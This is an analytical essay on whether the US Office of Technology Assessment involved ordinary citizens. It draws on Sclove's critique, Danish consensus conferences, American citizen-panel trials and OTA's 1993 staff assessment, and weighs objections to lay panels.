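OTA believed it already involved the public. In its account of its own process, "public participation" meant advisory panels, workshops, outside review and informal conversations with staff. The agency thought these contacts helped it notice where technically trained people and lay citizens saw a subject differently.

In *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), Richard Sclove argued that OTA's studies mostly brought in experts and organized interests. Sclove had organized some of the first American experiments with citizen panels, so he had a stake in the question. He showed a draft to Daryl Chubin, who had written the 1993 staff assessment with four others. Chubin called the charge "outrageous" and replied that OTA's process "was nothing if not participatory". He thought the most telling criticism of a report was a stakeholder's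 complaint that OTA had not asked for their views.

The two men were partly talking about different groups, stakeholders and ordinary citizens. A union or trade association represents an interest its members already recognize, and the person it sends to a panel often knows the technology well. Ordinary citizens have no particular stake in the field or special knowledge of it, and assessors seldom ask for their opinions.

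Sclove illustrated the gap with an imaginary OTA study. Cars, air conditioning, window screens and suburban streets without sidewalks helped to reduce casual socializing among American neighbors. If OTA had studied them in advance, the consumer representative on the panel would have asked about price and safety, the union official about jobs, and the environmentalist about pollution. Probably nobody would have asked whether neighbors would talk to one another less. A good sociologist might have raised the question, but in general, when an interest is spread thinly over many people, few of them have much reason to organize and send someone to a panel.

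OTA occasionally did more to include the public. It tried lay participation in a 1976 study, but this did not become a model for later projects. For a 1991 study of health services for adolescents, it set up an advisory panel of 21 young people aged 10 to 19.

### Sclove's argument about hidden values

Sclove started from the claim that every technology assessment rests on values. Staff have to decide which effects to study, what counts as a benefit and how to read ambiguous data, and they cannot make these choices from the facts alone.

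He then noted that OTA's staff routinely considered efficiency, economic growth, health and safety, the environment and national security. In a shorter version of the argument, published in Issues in Science and Technology as *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, he asked why an assessor should always consider growth and productivity but not work satisfaction, parenting, race relations or the power of corporations over workers and local communities. Most people want economic growth, but some scholars dispute it as a goal, so including it and leaving out work satisfaction is a value judgment.

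Sclove accepted that OTA made such judgments but objected that it did not say so, and therefore presented a selective list of effects as an impartial one. Gibbons once explained that, under his direction, OTA sometimes offered an even number of options so that nobody would assume it preferred the middle one. This kept the options balanced, but it did not show readers which effects the staff had decided to leave out.

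Finally, the argument holds that the experts who make these choices may have a lot in common even when they disagree about a technology. They tend to be highly educated and affluent, and in OTA's day they were disproportionately white and male. Many also benefit from research funding. Sclove suspected that they played down moral questions, usually without realizing it, because their authority comes from technical ones. If so, putting opposing experts on a panel would not bring out values that none of them held or felt free to express, and an assessor would need to ask laypeople as well.

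OTA's record only partly supports this argument. *Automation of America's Offices* (1985) covered the quality of working life, including stress and effects on women and minorities. It also gave some space to job satisfaction, though Sclove thought it paid more attention to what was easy to measure. *Critical Connections* openly set out competing visions of what communication is for. At most, OTA tended to neglect some values and leave others undeclared, and Sclove's evidence for this is mainly examples.

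Sclove's best example compares OTA's 1988 study of human genome research with a 1989 report on the same subject by a panel of Danish citizens. OTA's summary described the division of resources between genome research and other biology as "the core issue". One chapter covered ethics, in 11 of the report's 218 pages. By Sclove's reading, none of that chapter's ideas appeared in the 15-page summary, the only part that most congressional readers would see. The Danish panel opened with its social and ethical concerns. It recalled the eugenics programs of the 1930s, and 14 of its 15 members wanted a law that would, in most circumstances, ban screening fetuses for traits such as color blindness or left-handedness.

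OTA was writing for committees that help decide research budgets, so it naturally emphasized the division of resources. Its report also had far more technical detail, as Sclove acknowledged. But the staff chose to leave the ethics out of the summary, and someone who read only the summary could not have known about that choice.

### Whether an assessor should claim to be neutral

Sclove wanted any new office to remain strictly nonpartisan. On issues where people's values differ sharply, he suggested that it publish majority and minority reports, or several analyses that each start from a declared point of view.

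Delvenne and Parotte (2019), two researchers at the University of Liège, went further in *Breaking the myth of neutrality*. They argued that technology assessors should make their own political identities explicit, because assessment is itself a form of politics. They drew on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who sees conflict as a permanent part of democracy that no amount of discussion will remove.

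Sadowski (2015), in *Office of Technology Assessment*, focused more on the institution, combining a critique of OTA's lack of public participation with a history of the 1972 Act and how the agency implemented it. Sadowski and Guston, in *Technology Assessment in the USA*, also pointed out that without OTA the country had no central organization to develop new assessment methods or establish good practice. On this view, the closure made it harder to include the public, because it removed the obvious place to try out citizen participation.

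A rebuilt OTA could state its values and consult citizens without taking sides between the parties. But it could hardly follow Delvenne and Parotte's advice, because a bipartisan board would be unlikely to release reports by staff who had declared their politics.

An office can still be open about some commitments, such as a commitment to democracy, which members of both parties could accept. In *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, Delvenne and Parotte quote Armin Grunwald, head of the German parliament's technology assessment office, as saying that the field is "obliged to democracy".

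### How a Danish consensus conference works

Sclove's remedy was participatory technology assessment, in which lay citizens learn about a subject, deliberate and report their views. The Danish Board of Technology, an agency serving the Danish Parliament, pioneered one widely copied form, the consensus conference, in the late 1980s.

The Danish Board chooses a subject that Parliament will soon have to deal with and appoints a balanced steering committee. It then advertises in newspapers or writes to a random sample of 2,000 people. Volunteers send in a one-page letter about themselves. From the 100 to 200 who usually reply, the Board picks about 15 people who roughly reflect the population and have no special knowledge of or interest in the subject.

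The citizens meet for two preparatory weekends, where they discuss background papers and write the questions they want answered. The Board uses these questions to choose a panel of experts, which can include stakeholders. A four-day public meeting follows in the Parliament building:

- On the first day, each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions.
- On the second day, the citizens cross-examine the experts, who then leave.
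- The citizens spend the rest of the second day and the third writing a report, typically of 15 to 30 pages. Despite the method's name, they can record disagreements.
- On the last day, the experts may correct factual errors but not comment on anything else, and the citizens present their report to the press.

Unlike OTA's outside panelists and reviewers, the Danish citizens control the text, and they set the questions at the start.

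The citizens' reports are only advisory, but some have influenced legislation. Sclove credits conferences in the late 1980s with helping to persuade the Danish Parliament to limit genetic screening in hiring and insurance.

### Two American trials

By 2010, American universities and nonprofit organizations had tried European participatory methods at least 16 times. The first national trial was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, which brought together 74 people from six states to consider technologies that might radically enhance human abilities. They read a 61-page background document and met for a weekend at six sites. Over the following weeks, they questioned experts and compared views in nine two-hour online sessions. They then met for a second weekend, and each site wrote its own report.

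The share of participants who expected the benefits of enhancement to exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 percent, or by about a dozen people if all 74 answered. The groups at all six sites worried about whether government regulation would be effective, and five of the groups gave treating disease a higher priority for funding than enhancement research.

The forum had little visible effect on policy. Its organizers briefed Congress, and Sclove saw signs that the forum might have influenced a 2009 Senate bill on nanotechnology, which called for "deliberative public input" in decisions. That clause was about consulting the public, though, and settled nothing about enhancement.

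A smaller panel in Boston in 2006 was more closely tied to a real decision. Its 15 members, including a truck driver and an attorney, discussed biomonitoring, the measurement of chemicals in people's bodies. They proposed keeping the results out of a person's medical records unless the person agreed, and using the data to encourage safer chemicals. Experts had apparently not made either suggestion before. California, the first state to set up a biomonitoring program, used the panel's statement in workshops on the program's design.

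Thomas Burke, who had chaired an expert study of biomonitoring for the National Research Council, said publicly that the panel had "moved biomonitoring forward". He was not independent of the panel, because he had served on its steering committee.

### What the 1993 findings add

In the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 staff assessment of its work, five staff rated how well 18 reports analyzed the positions of stakeholders. The average was 3 out of 5, with five reports rated very good or excellent and six rated fair or poor. The same reports averaged about 4 for their treatment of federal policy, the law and institutions. Only eight of the reports discussed who supported the policy options or how the options would affect different groups, including the public. Several congressional staff said they would like more of this kind of discussion. The reviewers did not test whether citizen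 panels would have improved OTA's work.

These ratings weaken Chubin's defense. OTA relied on panels and reviewers to bring in outside interests, yet a third of these hand-picked reports were weak at explaining where those interests stood. The ratings are much less informative about lay citizens, because a report could have earned a 5 by setting out the views of every company and union involved, even if its staff never talked to an ordinary person.

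The team also found that about 70 percent of OTA's 131 analysts had advanced degrees, 45 percent had their highest degree in natural science or engineering, and few were African American or Hispanic. The team thought the makeup of the staff might affect whom OTA chose for its panels and contracts. One outside expert told the team that the choice of staff and panelists made "a big difference in the way arguments are framed".

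This supports Sclove's point that experts can share a narrow background, but the team reported a concern and did not measure an effect. A more diverse staff would have been worth hiring because it might well have noticed more. It would still have been made up of experts, though, so it would have answered only part of his criticism.

### Objections to citizen panels

Fifteen people cannot statistically represent a country, especially when they are volunteers. The Danish Board wrote to 2,000 people and received 200 replies, so at least nine in ten of those it wrote to did not reply. Sclove once called participants in such panels "randomly chosen", but elsewhere he conceded that the Danish ones were not a random sample.

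Including more people does not necessarily solve this problem. In September 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries spent a day deliberating in a project called World Wide Views on Global Warming. Of the American participants, 87 percent wanted developed countries to cut their emissions to at least 25 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, a much more ambitious goal than President Obama had proposed. But all five American sites were in large metropolitan areas, so the result may reflect the views of city residents willing to give up a day to discuss climate policy rather than what Americans in general think once they know more about it.

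The 2008 forum is more reassuring because six groups in different states wrote separate reports and agreed on several main points. But all six had read the same background document and questioned the same experts, so a slant in either could have skewed all six reports the same way. A citizen panel is therefore better evidence of which concerns people raise once they are informed than of how many Americans share them.

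Members of Congress can also object that representing the public is their job. Several have wondered whether citizen panels would usurp their authority or merely duplicate public hearings. The first worry seems weak, since the panels only give advice. Sclove replied to the second that hearings mostly give a voice to experts and organized groups, and that members cannot know what their constituents would think of a technology that does not yet exist. The 2008 forum supports his latter point, because a poll taken at the start would have shown more optimism than the participants felt a month later. But panelists, unlike members of Congress, cannot be voted out. On a question such as fetal screening, a legislator should probably give more weight to the Danish citizens' reasons than to the fact that 14 of the 15 agreed.

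According to Sclove, citizen panels usually take 2 to 12 months, compared with about two years for an OTA study. He estimated that an American consensus conference with 24 citizens would cost $400,000 to $800,000, against $700,000 to $1.4 million for a typical OTA study in 2009 dollars. This comparison overstates the panels' advantage, because they are quick largely as a result of relying on existing research and skipping the extensive outside review that OTA's reports went through. A committee that wanted new research as well as citizens' views would have to pay for both. The 2008 forum cost about $500,000, which even without adjusting for inflation is a twelfth of the latest budget request for a new congressional office.

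Cheaper methods give citizens less time and less control over the questions. World Wide Views cost about $900 per participant, compared with about $18,000 for a typical European consensus conference. But its participants had only a day, and they all worked through the same set of questions instead of writing their own.

It is harder to tell whether a European method would suit Congress. The trials show that Americans are willing and able to do the work, but nearly all the trials were university research projects, and most had no link to a government decision. The Danish Board had from its founding a duty to encourage public debate, and it subsidized more than 600 local debates on biotechnology, whereas OTA's duty was to inform Congress. Sclove himself thought a network of universities, science museums and policy institutes was more promising in the short run. He expected the staff of a revived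 OTA to remember what had happened to the first one and to avoid experiments.

He also passed on a suggestion that, to connect panels to decisions, whoever commissions a panel should wait for its report before deciding and then respond to it formally. Some British local authorities have agreed by contract to give such a response when commissioning citizens' juries, which work in a similar way. A committee chair in Congress could easily make the same promise, though it would not bind the other members.

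A new office could also use both methods on the same subject. In 1993, the citizens in a Dutch consensus conference on animal biotechnology started from the technical work in an existing OTA study.
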